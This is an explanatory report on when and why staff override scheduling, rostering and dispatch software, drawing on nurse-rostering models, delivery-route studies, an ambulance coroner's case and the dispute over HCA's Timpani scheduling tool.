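# When staff override scheduling, staffing and dispatch software

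## What is an override of scheduling or dispatch software?

An override is a person's decision to replace what scheduling or dispatch software recommended or set. For example, a charge nurse (the senior nurse who runs a ward during a shift) might take a tired colleague off the night shift, or a driver might visit stops in a different order from the one on the screen. Scheduling software draws up work rosters and appointment times. Dispatch and routing software picks which worker or vehicle goes to which job, and in what order. Hospitals, shops, call centers, parcel firms and ambulance services all use such software. The wider practice of using software to assign, schedule, monitor or evaluate work is called algorithmic management.

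Staff sometimes override the software to spare someone harm. Why they would need to depends on what the software computes and what it leaves out.

### How rostering software works

*Staffing and scheduling under nonstationary demand for service* (Defraeye and Van Nieuwenhuyse, 2015) lists four steps in planning personnel. First, the planner uses past data to forecast how many calls, patients or customers will arrive, and when. Second, the planner uses the forecast to set the number of staff for each interval of the day, usually 15 minutes to an hour long, so as to meet a service target at the lowest cost. Third, the planner decides how many people will work each type of shift, so that the shifts together cover those requirements. Fourth, the planner assigns individual employees to the shifts. Late changes, such as when someone calls in sick, can add a fifth step.

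An error in the forecast causes an error in the roster, however well the software matches names to shifts. Suppose a clinic expects 24 patients between nine and ten, and one nurse can see six patients an hour. The clinic needs four nurses for that hour, plus some slack because patients do not arrive evenly spaced. If 36 patients come, it needs two more nurses.

The naming step uses the most detailed information. The tool at the American hospital chain HCA Healthcare takes in staff preferences, competencies and scheduling rules and runs millions of scenarios, according to the company's *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025). To rank those scenarios, a program needs an objective function, which is the quantity it tries to minimize or maximize, such as labor cost or travel time. It also needs constraints. Every schedule or route must meet the hard constraints.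 A program may break a soft constraint, but each breach adds a penalty to the objective function. *Roster Evaluation Based on Classifiers for the Nurse Rostering Problem* (2018) calls a roster feasible if it meets all the hard constraints, and the best roster is the feasible one with the lowest total penalty.

### A roster for four nurses

Suppose a ward has four nurses, Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev, and needs to fill an early, a late and a night shift on Tuesday. *Second International Nurse Rostering Competition (INRC-II)* (Ceschia, Dang and colleagues, 2015) sets the rules for an academic contest in building nurse rosters, and this example can use a few of them.

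The hard constraints are that each nurse works at most one shift a day, that every shift has at least one nurse, and that nobody goes from a night shift to an early or late shift the next day. (The contest lets each test case define its own forbidden successions; these two come from *A branch-and-price approach for the nurse rostering problem with multiple units* (2023).) There are two soft constraints. The ward would like a second nurse on the early shift, and going without one costs 30 points. Giving a nurse a shift that he or she asked not to work costs 10. The objective function is then

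Z = 30m + 10u,

where m is the number of missing nurses, u is the number of unwanted assignments, and a smaller Z is better.

Ana worked Monday night and has asked for Tuesday off. Ben and Carla have each asked not to work the late shift. Dev has made no request. Here are four of the possible rosters:

| Roster | Early | Late | Night | Off | Penalty Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ben, Carla | Dev | Ana | none | 10 |
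| 2 | Carla, Dev | Ben | Ana | none | 20 |
| 3 | Ben | Dev | Carla | Ana | 30 |
| 4 | Ana, Ben | Dev | Carla | none | infeasible |

Roster 4 is infeasible whatever its score, because Ana would go from a night shift to an early one. The first roster has the lowest penalty of the feasible ones. Giving Ana the day off always leaves the early shift one nurse short, which adds a penalty of 30, while ignoring her request adds 10. So the software assigns Ana a second night in a row.

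Suppose the charge nurse knows that Ana has a sick child at home and has not slept since Monday's shift ended. Facts like these, which the person on the spot knows and the software does not have, are private information. The charge nurse switches to roster 3, which triples the penalty and so makes the roster worse by the software's measure. Whether it is actually worse depends on how tired Ana is and how well the early shift copes with one nurse.

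The outcome depended largely on the weights. The software would have given Ana the day off by itself if a refused day off had carried a penalty of more than 30 points, or if a hard constraint had ruled out two nights in a row. Somebody chose those numbers, in the contest as in any hospital, and somebody also chose what to leave out. Van den Bergh, Beliën and colleagues (2012), in *Personnel scheduling*, reviewed 291 articles on the subject. Almost three quarters of the technical ones made sufficient staffing a hard constraint. Articles that tried to share work fairly among employees nearly always used soft constraints to do so. Many left out breaks altogether, and the review cites an earlier survey in which only 18% of 64 papers scheduled short rest breaks. These are research models from 2012 and before, and commercial products may do better. But if a model leaves out breaks, staff have to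 fit them in during the shift.

### How routing and dispatch software works

Routing software starts from a table of predicted travel times. *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2021) describes the data from a 2021 research contest on delivery routes run by Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For each stop, the data include the travel time in seconds to every other stop on the route, the delivery window, the package sizes and a zone code. The table has a separate entry for each direction because traffic can make a trip between two stops slower one way than the other.

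The standard routing task is to find the order of stops with the least total travel time. Mathematicians call this the travelling salesman problem, or the vehicle routing problem when there are several vehicles. With three stops, a program can add up the time for each of the six possible orders, but twenty stops have more than two billion billion possible orders, too many to check one by one. Programs therefore often start with a reasonable route, try small changes such as moving one stop or reversing the order of several consecutive stops, and keep the changes that save time.

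A firm may not want the fastest route. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) gives an example from the Amazon data in which the fastest order of stops took 172 minutes and Amazon's own plan took 177. The paper suggests that a driver or planner could justify the extra five minutes by saying the route is safer or easier to drive. That is plausible, but nobody measured the safety of either route.

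Dispatch is harder in one respect, because new jobs arrive while the vehicles are already out. In practice, ambulance dispatchers follow simple rules, such as sending the nearest idle vehicle, according to *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services* (2025). This gets help to the current caller quickly but doesn't account for the next one, who may live in the district the ambulance has just left. *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* (2026) surveys alternatives. One keeps the nearest-vehicle rule for urgent calls and, for less urgent ones, sends the least-used ambulance that can arrive within a set time. That should even out the load on crews somewhat, although the rule is based on vehicle use rather than crew fatigue.

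### Overrides, deviations and welfare overrides

A deviation is any difference between the plan and what happened, whether or not anyone recorded a decision to depart from the plan. A closed road or an absent customer can cause a deviation without anyone overruling the software. The distinction matters because vehicle tracking captures deviations far more readily than it captures decisions.

Identifying a deviation requires knowing the plan, and researchers do not always have it. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) finds that Amazon drivers' actual routes differ systematically from the shortest-time tours, with drivers tending to group their stops by zone. However, the shortest-time tour is the researchers' benchmark, not Amazon's plan. Amazon's planned route in the 177-minute example also kept stops in clusters, so a driver who followed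 such a plan exactly would still differ from the benchmark. The delivery firm in *Don't Fake It If You Can't Make It* (2026) allocates the parcels but leaves the order and the route to the people who deliver them, so they have no planned route to deviate from.

A welfare override is an override made to protect a worker, patient or customer from harm, such as fatigue, danger, a missed break or unsafe staffing. Because the definition depends on purpose, it includes overrides that were meant to protect someone but failed, and excludes those made for another purpose that happened to protect someone.

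A frontline worker, dispatcher, charge nurse or manager may override the software, and the override may affect their own welfare or that of a colleague, patient or customer. A driver may protect herself by taking a break that her route left no time for, or protect a customer by reordering her stops to deliver medicine sooner. A dispatcher may hold back a crew that has just come from a bad accident, for the crew's sake, or send a closer ambulance than the software proposed because the caller sounds worse than the assigned category suggests. Charge nurses rearrange shifts already under way, while managers mostly change the draft roster beforehand. *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores* (Kwon, 2024) includes a study of store managers who override an AI tool that forecasts demand and schedules labor. The study is about productivity, so it provides evidence about managers' overrides but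 only indirectly about welfare.

What a person can know when overriding the software depends on their role. The driver can see the ice on the steps but not the rest of the fleet, while the dispatcher can see the fleet but not the steps. Asking staff to write down what they know only partly solves this problem. Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling*, note that expert schedulers often have difficulty describing how they decide. A single override can also help one person and disadvantage another, as in roster 3, where Ana gets her sleep but Ben works the early shift alone.

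### Advisory, default and enforced systems

Software also differs in how much authority an organization gives it. An advisory system may recommend an ambulance, but none is sent until the dispatcher sends one. A default system's plan takes effect unless someone changes it. An enforced system blocks or restricts changes, for example by preventing staff from saving a roster that exceeds the labor budget.

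Many rostering products are at or near the default level. NICE CXone's *Schedule Shifts*, a help page for call-center software, describes schedules that the program generates from a staffing plan and that a manager can edit before publishing. Infor's *Labor Forecasting and Schedule Optimization* describes software that also lets the manager edit, and that shows a new quality score under the original after each change, along with the difference. If Ana's charge nurse used this software, she would see her decision recorded as a drop in the score.

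An organization can enforce the software's schedule by monitoring managers as well as by locking the schedule against changes. A vendor's product page, *Labor Forecasting Software*, advertises staffing ratios that "enforce scheduling standards" and live reports that show whether managers follow the forecast, giving managers "all of the tools and none of the excuses". With such reports, a manager can still add a nurse or a cashier, but a superior will see it.

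People often describe all these arrangements as having a "human in the loop", meaning that a person takes part in the decision before it takes effect. The phrase means something different at each level. In an advisory system, it means that a person decides, but this can be true only on paper because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) argues that if operators accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, even though a human has the final say. The Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, applies similar reasoning to EU privacy law, which restricts decisions "based solely" on automated processing. Its *Evaluating human intervention in automated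 decisions* says that routinely applying the output without any influence on the result does not count as human involvement.

In a default system, someone is supposed to review the plan and be able to change it, which takes time. HCA's managers review each generated schedule, and Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses' schedules* reports that they now spend one hour a month making schedules instead of 10 to 20. Spending less time on schedules may also give them fewer chances to notice that somebody like Ana is on her second night. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) asks for realistic time limits, a maximum workload for each reviewer and a job description that explicitly states that the reviewer may override.

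In an enforced system, a person may see a problem but be unable to fix it. They can only ask someone with more authority, and whether that helps depends on how quickly the answer comes. The EU's AI Act requires more for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The people who oversee them must be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output", according to the law's text as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*.

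### Other motives, and what the records show

Staff also override software for reasons unrelated to anyone's welfare, such as habit, convenience or distrust. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (2026) assumes in its model that travelers who reject route guidance fall back on a familiar or direct route. A driver may put the stops near home last because it is convenient. Some people distrust the program, and researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to reject a machine's advice, especially after seeing it err, even when it outperforms people.

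Some overrides serve other people's wishes or a department's own figures. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* reports on managers who could overrule a model that recommended which products shops should stock. Overrides towards not stocking a product made up 7% of the total in company-owned stores and 37% in independent stores. The higher share in independent stores was in line with what the owners preferred, and the resulting decisions were worse. Hospital wards have similar pressures, although their decisions are about scheduling rather than stock. A charge nurse who refuses to lend a nurse to the ward next door may be protecting patients, the ward's staffing numbers, or both.

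These cases look alike to an outsider. In interviews for *When Data Becomes Judgment* (2026), a study of food-delivery platforms, customers who saw a courier leave the direct route on the map tended to interpret it as opportunism. One interviewee acknowledged that some couriers take indirect routes because they combine too many orders, but attributed most odd routes to unexpected operational constraints. *Preference-Aware Delivery Planning for Last-Mile Logistics* (2023) also reports that drivers change routes to suit their own constraints or to use their knowledge of the area, and that either kind of change can use extra fuel and time.

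Records seldom show why someone overrode the software. A list of stops and times doesn't show whether a driver was avoiding a dangerous turn or going to a favorite café. The EDPS checklist calls for organizations to record and analyze every override, but a log that stores only the old value, the new value and the user's name also omits the reason. Researchers therefore tend to count all overrides, or all deviations, together, without separating out those made for the sake of a tired nurse or a worried patient.

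## Why do drivers leave the planned route, and what does it cost?

Drivers leave planned routes for many reasons, some of which concern welfare, such as a closed or unlit road, extreme heat, a dog, or the need for a toilet. Most evidence about these reasons comes from interviews, lawsuits and inquests. Tracking data provide most of the evidence about cost but seldom include the reasons.

### Storms, heat and toilets at Amazon's contractors

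In the winter of 2023, a record storm hit Southern California, and officials closed major roads. Johnathon Ervin, whose small Palmdale firm, Battle-Tested Strategies, delivered packages only for Amazon, thought his drivers should stay home. *What Trump Delivered for Amazon* (Eidelson, 2026), a Bloomberg Businessweek article, gives his account of what followed. The manager of the local Amazon warehouse told him to send the drivers out. Ervin sent back phone videos of snowy roads blocked by orange cones and a police car. The manager replied that "Central Ops" required a delivery attempt, and would not put Ervin in touch with anyone there. Ervin believed that refusing would put his contract at risk, and he says his team eventually tried to follow the order.

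Someone wanted to override the order for welfare reasons but did not. The account also does not show that the order came from software. Ervin heard it from a manager, who attributed it to an office that Ervin could not reach.

Amazon disputes this account. The company told Eidelson that it monitors its operations around the clock, uses its own tool to flag severe weather, gives contractors a plan for making adjustments, and can contact drivers directly to let them shelter or take breaks. It also said that owners like Ervin "have full control over their operations". Amazon ended his contract a couple of months after the storm, citing "repeated safety violations", including vehicles with faulty brakes. In his lawsuit, Ervin says that these reasons are unsubstantiated and that Amazon was retaliating against him as a whistleblower. Amazon denies every allegation in the suit and has had it moved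 into arbitration. The storm and the road closures are public knowledge, but Ervin is the only source for the conversation with the manager.

Ervin tells a similar story about a day in 2022 when the temperature reached 107°F (about 42°C). He says an Amazon representative complained that his drivers were behind, and he answered that Amazon had not applied its own policy of easing workloads in extreme heat. By his account, the representative said it was too late to change the day's assignments, asked for written affidavits from any driver too sick to work, and threatened him with breach of contract when he said some packages would have to wait. Amazon denies that Ervin pushed for heat protections and says he broke its rules by failing to maintain the air conditioning in his vans. Ervin says he reported the faulty air conditioning himself.

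The evidence on toilets and breaks comes from drivers. Eidelson interviewed a dozen who had worked for other Amazon contractors in three states. They described workloads that could reach 30 stops an hour in some urban areas, and many said that urinating in bottles was still common. One said her manager had suggested a funnel. Amazon says drivers can use the restroom as needed, its app shows them where to find one, routes include several breaks, and most routes finish on time or early. Both accounts can be true, since an average route may have spare time while a bad one has none. The interviews can't show how common bad routes are.

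Company records that the US labor board obtained for a case against Amazon are firmer evidence, but of a narrower point. They show that Amazon told contractors to have drivers "trust your delivery route" even where it "may seem circular", because the design reduces left turns and other inefficient maneuvers. They also show that Amazon's systems used yellow, orange or red to mark places on a map where a driver had spent too long, which could include stops to cool down. The records don't establish that anyone punished drivers for such stops, although Ervin testified that Amazon staff asked him during shifts why his drivers had "stopped too much".

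Amazon and some drivers disagree about whether drivers may change the order of stops. The drivers told Eidelson that their managers made them follow the software's route exactly, even when it made no sense, to help the algorithm learn. Amazon says this is false and that the instruction to trust the route was a recommendation. A driver's freedom to reorder stops may depend on the contractor. Changing the order also solves only some problems, because it doesn't take any stops off the route. Michael Leib, who drove for Ervin, says that dogs bit him four times on the job, and he testified that Amazon promised to take one of the houses off his route but never did. Amazon says that it doesn't expect drivers to deliver where they feel unsafe and that its app lets them flag dogs.

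### Roads that drivers avoid

An older study comes closer to matching each departure from a route with a reason. In *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers*, Samson and Sumi (2019) followed 17 motorists, mostly in the Philippines and Japan, who used navigation apps or in-car systems. They recorded the road, the driver and usually the app's screen on 65 trips, and marked every point where the driver left the recommended route. They then played the clips back to the drivers and asked why.

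The drivers left the route 153 times and could give several reasons each time. They cited discomfort with the road in 27% of cases (about 41). One man skipped a narrow, dark shortcut because he thought it would be dangerous if someone was walking there. Another, driving a rental car, avoided a small back street. All six women in the study, and one of the eleven men, described leaving recommended roads because of poor street lighting. But the discomfort category also includes dislike of busy main roads, so it covers comfort as well as danger. Drivers cited practicality far more often, in 94% of cases. One, for example, avoided a toll road that would have saved him nothing before rush hour.

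Trips with at least one departure took 3.1 minutes longer on average than the app's estimate for the recommended route. With 53 trips and a standard deviation of 12.35 minutes, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly zero to 6.5 minutes. Trips with one departure ran about eight seconds over on average, while the eight trips with more than five departures ran almost 15 minutes over and accounted for most of the extra time. Repeated departures may have slowed those eight trips, or heavy traffic may have both slowed the drivers and led them to look for other roads. None of the drivers thought that leaving the route had made the trip longer.

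Samson and Sumi excluded people who drive for a living. Their motorists had no parcels to deliver, no dispatcher and no contract to lose, so the study shows that people will give up a little time to avoid a road that feels unsafe, but it doesn't show how often working drivers can do the same.

### Ambulance crews near the end of a shift

Ambulance control rooms log each assignment and cancellation, and a coroner may examine those logs after a death. At about 1:30 a.m. on 1 June 2023, Lucas Pollard, aged 14, crashed an electric moped in Leighton Buzzard, in the south of England. The dispatch software automatically sent a solo paramedic who was three minutes away. A dispatcher immediately cancelled the assignment because the ambulance service's end-of-shift policy barred crews about to finish from taking calls with the code given to this one. The two ambulances assigned to the crash were each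 more than 20 minutes away, and the target average for such emergencies is seven minutes. The coroner's report, *Lucas Pollard* (Cummings, 2024), found that the boy would have died whatever help had come. But nobody could have known that during the call, and the coroner warned that applying the policy in the same way might threaten a patient's life in future.

The policy was meant to protect crews' welfare. A spokesperson told The Comet, a local newspaper, that the service had introduced it because delays in handing over patients at hospitals risked keeping crews well past the end of their shifts. Tired crews could give unsafe care, and late finishes delayed the start of their next shifts. The BBC's *Lucas Pollard* reports that in the last 30 minutes crews took only particular calls, such as cardiac arrests and maternity cases. The dispatcher's cancellation was therefore a welfare override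 of the software, made under a standing rule, though there is no record of whether the dispatcher considered how tired this paramedic was.

The rule also let a clinical coordinator or senior control-room clinician lift the 30-minute restriction and send the nearest vehicle, according to a clause the East of England Ambulance Service (2024) quoted in its reply to the coroner. Nobody referred the call to either of them. A critical care dispatcher, who was considering whether to send a specialist team by air, could see the first dispatcher's entries on screen, but the two never spoke. Cummings objected mainly to this lack of reassessment. Sparing a crew at the end of a shift does little harm when another vehicle is five minutes away but a great deal when the next one is twenty minutes away, so somebody has to check how far away it is.

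Other ambulance services handle the end of a shift differently. Scottish Ambulance Service's *Management of Shift Over Runs* (2026) sets out a trial rule, in force since April 2026, that sends crews in their final hour back to base and gives them only immediately life-threatening calls and major incidents. If one crew at a station is in its final hour and another is on a rest break, the crew on its break takes the call. AngelTrack's ambulance software leaves crews off its list of available crews if they could not finish the call before going off duty. The dispatcher can override this default by unticking a box to see those crews and then sending one.

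Passing over the nearest vehicle does not always harm patients as a group. In *Dynamic ambulance dispatching*, Jagtenberg, Bhulai and van der Mei (2016) simulated a rule that sometimes sends a vehicle other than the closest idle one. It cut the share of late arrivals by 18% but raised the average response time by 37%, so whether it is an improvement depends on the measure. The rule did not consider crew fatigue, and the cases here include no comparable figures for overrides meant to spare a crew. In Canberra, according to the ACT Emergency Services Agency's *Behind the scenes*, a control room coordinator oversees staff welfare while dispatchers assign vehicles, so noticing a tired crew is the coordinator's job.

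### The Shanghai courier study

*Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery* (Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, 2025) is a much larger attempt to measure the cost, in this case for parcel delivery. It uses six months of records from Cainiao, a large Chinese logistics firm, covering 1.4 million deliveries in Shanghai. The researchers split each courier's day into separate routes wherever there was a gap of two hours or more between deliveries. They kept routes of 3 to 19 stops, because finding the exact optimum for longer ones took too much computing time. This left 54,390 routes.

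The records show the order in which couriers visited their stops but no planned order, so the researchers computed one. They took the driving distance between each pair of stops from a public map service. A machine-learning model, trained on about 750,000 actual trips between stops, predicted the speed from the location, the hour and the day of the week. The researchers divided distance by speed to predict each travel time, and used a program to find the order of the remaining stops with the least total time. After each delivery, they checked whether the courier had gone to the next stop in this order, then recomputed the order from the courier's new position.

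Couriers went to the computed next stop 47% of the time. They did so in 65% of cases with two packages left and in fewer than 30% with 14 or more left. A random choice among 14 stops would match the program's about 7% of the time, so the couriers agreed with the program far more often than by chance.

To find out what drew couriers elsewhere, the researchers fitted a standard choice model, the multinomial logit. It gives each remaining stop a score V, and the chance that the courier picks a stop is exp(V) for that stop divided by the sum of exp(V) over all the remaining stops. Leaving out one negligible term, for whether the stop lay to the courier's left, the estimated score is

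V = 0.501r − 1.265 ln(1 + d) − 0.318 ln(1 + t) + 0.393e,

where r is 1 if the stop comes next on the computed route and 0 otherwise, d is its distance in kilometers, t is the predicted time in minutes, and e is 1 if the stop lies on the outer edge of the area still to be covered.

Suppose a courier has two stops left, both on the edge. The computed route goes first to the one that is 2 km and 20 minutes away, while the other is 0.5 km and 10 minutes away. Leaving out the edge term, which is the same for both, the farther stop scores about −1.86 and the nearer one about −1.28, so the model gives the nearer stop a 64% chance of being chosen first. Being next on the computed route multiplies a stop's odds by 1.65, but a large difference in distance outweighs that. Couriers favored nearby stops more strongly when many packages remained and during the evening rush hour.

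Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul interpret this as a preference for quick wins. A courier who always takes the nearest stop completes a run of deliveries early but may then face long trips between the remaining stops. They estimate that the couriers' chosen orders had predicted travel times averaging 91% above the optimum, with a median of 54%. The median describes the typical route better because a few extremely long routes raise the average. About 6% of the routes matched or beat the computed one.

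### Why new couriers did worse

Couriers with 11 or fewer days of previous work had routes 125% above the optimum on average, compared with 83% for the rest. The paper's explanation is that, with experience, couriers learned to give less weight to distance and became more willing to accept a long trip now to save time later. Its own breakdown complicates this explanation. The table below compares the two groups on all routes, and then only on routes where consecutive stops were always at least 100 meters apart. The last column compares the time couriers took with the time the model predicted for the same order of stops.

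| Routes | Days worked before | Extra predicted time from stop order, mean | Same, median | Actual time above prediction, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | more than 11 | 83% | 54% | 48% |
| All | 11 or fewer | 125% | 55% | 72% |
| No hop under 100 m | more than 11 | 37% | 24% | 34% |
| No hop under 100 m | 11 or fewer | 37% | 21% | 55% |

The typical new courier ordered stops about as well as the typical experienced one. The gap in the averages came from a minority of very poor routes, and it disappeared when the researchers excluded routes with very short hops. New couriers still took longer to complete the same kind of sequence, as the last column shows, perhaps because they had not yet learned where to park and which entrance to use. The experienced group also includes only people who stayed in the job, and some slow couriers may have left early.

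### What the Shanghai benchmark leaves out

Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul write of couriers deviating from "algorithmic recommendations", but they say they do not know which navigation tools the couriers had. Some couriers may never have seen a recommendation, in which case they did not override one. Like the research on Amazon routes in the previous section, the study measures how much what people did differed from an optimum that researchers calculated afterwards.

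Very short hops also inflate the headline figure. Moving between two addresses less than 100 meters apart took 12.4 minutes on average, since that time includes handing over the package. A typical hop took about seven times as long as the model predicted. Leaving the same minutes out of both routes makes the percentage difference between them look bigger. Suppose the model predicts 40 minutes for the best order and 60 for the courier's, which is 50% more. If both orders also involve 40 minutes of handovers that the model missed, the true times are 80 and 100 minutes, and the courier's order is only 25% longer. On the 14,936 routes without such hops, the average excess was 37% and the median 24%. Those routes were also mostly short, which explains some of the drop, but the excess was smaller among both short and long routes. A median excess of 24% is still a substantial loss if time is all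 that matters.

The median route also took 51% longer than the model predicted for the courier's own order of stops. Couriers who dodged jams should have beaten the predicted times, so the authors infer that couriers were not reacting to traffic the model had missed. This is a fair argument about traffic, but it is little help in judging other reasons, because any rest shorter than two hours counts as time on the route. A courier who ate lunch in the shade looks the same in the data as one who got lost.

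Travel time also leaves out parking, effort and safety. A courier who has found a parking space may walk to several nearby doors before moving the vehicle, which would look the same as a preference for short distances. The records contain no package weights or customer details, so a courier who delivered the heaviest box first, or waited until an office opened, appears to have made a mistake. The authors mention that couriers may avoid streets near schools in the morning. A measure that counts only minutes would record this detour only as a loss, so it is biased against overrides made for safety. The study can't show whether the Shanghai couriers left the route for someone's welfare or out of impatience.

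The right remedy depends on why couriers leave the route. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul suggest showing them only two or three possible next stops and hiding the rest, though they say the idea needs an experiment. This might save time if couriers are merely impatient, but if they are planning around a toilet or a steep staircase, it would take away the information they plan with. Other researchers try to learn from drivers' choices. *Predicting Drivers’ Route Trajectories in Last-Mile Delivery* (2023), for example, describes a model trained to predict the order that Amazon drivers actually follow.

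### Departures from a real plan

*Learning from Route Plan Deviation in Last-Mile Delivery* (Li and Phillips, 2018), an earlier student project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, analyzed a year of deliveries by a large soft drink company in Mexico and the United States. Unlike the Shanghai study, it had the company's planned order of stops. Crews deviated from that order on 75% of 55,525 routes, and on the routes where they did, about 55% of the segments differed from the plan. The Shanghai paper mistakenly cites the 75% as a share of deliveries. The true share of routes may be lower, because Li and Phillips excluded depots and months with no recorded deviations, assuming the data were faulty.

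Measured in straight lines between stops, the routes that departed from the plan were 2.6% longer than planned. This figure isn't directly comparable with the Shanghai one, because it compares distance with a company's plan, while the Shanghai figure compares predicted time with a computed optimum. Still, it shows that crews can change the order of stops on most routes and add very little distance. The increase was much larger in Mexico, where crews changed 46% of their routes and added 12.1% to the distance of those routes, than in the United States, where crews changed 80% and added 1.7%.

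On routes with more customers, crews in both countries were more likely to leave the plan and added proportionally more distance. Li and Phillips concluded that the departures were "not adding economic value". Their data covered the routes but not the drivers, and they reported that their models explained only about half of the variation in drivers' behavior. If a crew drove an extra kilometer to unload heavy crates before the afternoon heat, that departure would still count as adding no value.

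## What happens when hospital and clinic staff disagree with an automated schedule?

A nurse can't change her roster on her own, as a driver can usually change a planned route, because her ward would be a nurse short. Someone else has to agree to the change. Who should approve such changes is part of a public dispute over Timpani, a nurse-scheduling tool that HCA Healthcare, the largest hospital chain in the United States, built with the data company Palantir. Nurses say that Timpani ignores their requests, leaves shifts short of experienced staff and is hard to overrule. HCA says its nursing leaders make the final decisions. Nearly all the evidence comes from HCA or from members of a union that is campaigning against the tool.

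### How Timpani builds a schedule

Timpani combines a forecast of how busy each unit will be with a profile of each nurse. Machine learning produces the forecast, according to HealthTrust's *Leveraging data & technology for transformative healthcare solutions*, and the profile covers the nurse's skills and preferences, including requested days off. Timpani also uses cost data, according to MEDITECH's *HCA Healthcare's Michael Schlosser, MD, Senior VP of Care Transformation and Innovation*, a summary of a talk by the HCA executive in charge of the project. The program searches for a schedule that balances costs, patient demand and staff requests, and a nurse leader reviews the result. After the hospital posts the schedule, Timpani also provides staffing recommendations, as HCA's chief analytics officer explained in Becker's Hospital Review's *The 'immediate value' of AI at HCA*.

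These accounts list what goes into a schedule but not how much weight each item gets. In the earlier example of four nurses, Ana lost her day off because a missing nurse carried a penalty of 30 points and a refused request only 10. Without Timpani's weights, an outsider can't tell whether a request was refused because of a shortage of nurses, a tight labor budget or a low value placed on requests.

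HCA Healthcare says nurses helped set the priorities for its scheduling tool and asked for a good mix of experience and licenses on each unit. It says the developers began by asking staff at a Florida hospital about their problems and what they wanted from a new tool. Ben Spears, who leads the product, said the team had to find the "native — or human — knowledge" behind schedules and turn it into a systematic method. He also said no schedule could be perfect for everyone. When staff at one Tennessee hospital worried about machine errors, Chesaney Leach, a nursing director, promised to review the schedules herself.

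Timpani started in nine hospitals in 2023. By November 2026, HCA put the number at more than 130, according to El Financiero's *IA 'esclaviza' a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report. The chain has about 190 hospitals. Justice gives a figure of nearly 80 in *How HCA Healthcare uses scale to improve patient care*, an article for the American Medical Association, but that count may be older.

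### What nurses reported in autumn 2026

Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026) summarizes Wired magazine's interviews with several HCA nurses. Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse in Florida, had asked for 50 specific 12-hour shifts over four months. She said the scheduling tool, Timpani, gave her different ones more than half the time, often on consecutive days. She also recalled recent shifts on which all four of her colleagues were junior, and said she had delayed care for the sickest patients while she guided them through milder cases. Other nurses alleged that the tool routinely scheduled too few people, or too few experienced ones, particularly on Sundays.

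Lee Barker, a nurse at an HCA psychiatric center in Missouri, said Timpani assigned Barker a shift on a requested day off. Barker struggled to trade the shift and ended up postponing a long-planned doctor's appointment.

These are mostly complaints about schedules, and any overrides they describe are ones that nurses wanted but couldn't get. Some complaints clearly concern welfare, such as those about inexperienced teams looking after very sick patients. Others are ambiguous. A nurse may ask for Saturday off to recover from three long shifts or to go to a wedding, and the two requests look the same in a program that records only the date.

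In November the AI Now Institute, an American research group, published *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026). The report opens with a nurse called Susan, who arrives for a night shift she had asked not to work. All week she has tried and failed to find someone on the staff who can override the scheduling system. Susan is fictional, but her day is based on the experiences of real nurses, so her story illustrates a complaint rather than documenting a case.

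Wells and Park held eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses from six states, and a workshop with about 60 nurses. All the participants belonged to the union National Nurses United. The nurses they interviewed said that Timpani had scheduled six shifts in a row, ignored requests for leave and once left an intensive care unit badly short of staff, according to a Chinese news brief, 格隆汇's *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在"帮倒忙"* (2026). Wells and Park acknowledge that their sample is too small to show how common these experiences are or how they vary between types of hospital.

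HCA replied that the opinions of 16 union members aren't a measure of whether the software works. That is a good objection to any claim about how often problems occur, but a weaker answer to the report of six consecutive shifts, because even one case would be informative. If the report is accurate and nobody edited the schedule by hand, Timpani had no hard constraint against giving that nurse six shifts in a row.

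Union membership also matters in weighing the Wired interviews. Retzloff and Barker are both leaders in National Nurses United, which represents about 10,000 of HCA's 100,000 nurses. The union also objects to Palantir for reasons unrelated to rosters. Cardinal & Pine's *Asheville nurses protest AI software at NC's Mission Hospital* describes an August protest in Asheville, North Carolina, where a nurse named Rebecca Speas criticized the company's work for immigration enforcement. She also criticized Timpani, which she said often recommends "a skeleton crew". Her own hospital doesn't use Timpani, so she was presumably repeating what colleagues elsewhere had told her.

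The favorable testimony is selective in the same way, because HCA's magazine chose which staff to quote. They included Leach, who said she had more time to talk to patients, and a nurse in Florida who praised the tool's convenience.

### Who can change the schedule?

Nurses told Wired that some local managers could at first edit Timpani's schedules. The nurses said staff must now flag a problem shift to a central team at HCA's headquarters in Nashville, which reviews appeals without speaking to staff directly. Barker and Retzloff claim that after a denied appeal, attempts to swap the shift with a colleague succeed only about half the time.

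If this is right, Timpani's schedules at those hospitals have moved from being defaults, which stand unless someone local changes them, toward being enforced. HCA says that nursing leaders, not the software, make the final decisions, and a spokesperson for its North Carolina hospitals said Timpani "does not independently make scheduling decisions". Both accounts could be true, since a nursing director may approve every draft but have no power to alter it once it is posted, and the central team may include nursing leaders. A more useful test is whether a ward manager who sees on Friday that Sunday's team is too junior can change it before Sunday.

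When a manager grants one nurse's request, another nurse often gets the unwanted shift, and a central team deciding appeals may be less inclined than the manager to favor friends. A central team can also apply the same rule at every hospital, but it knows less about each ward. Retzloff's worry about a shift with four junior colleagues depended on who they were and how sick the patients were, and an appeals form may not capture either.

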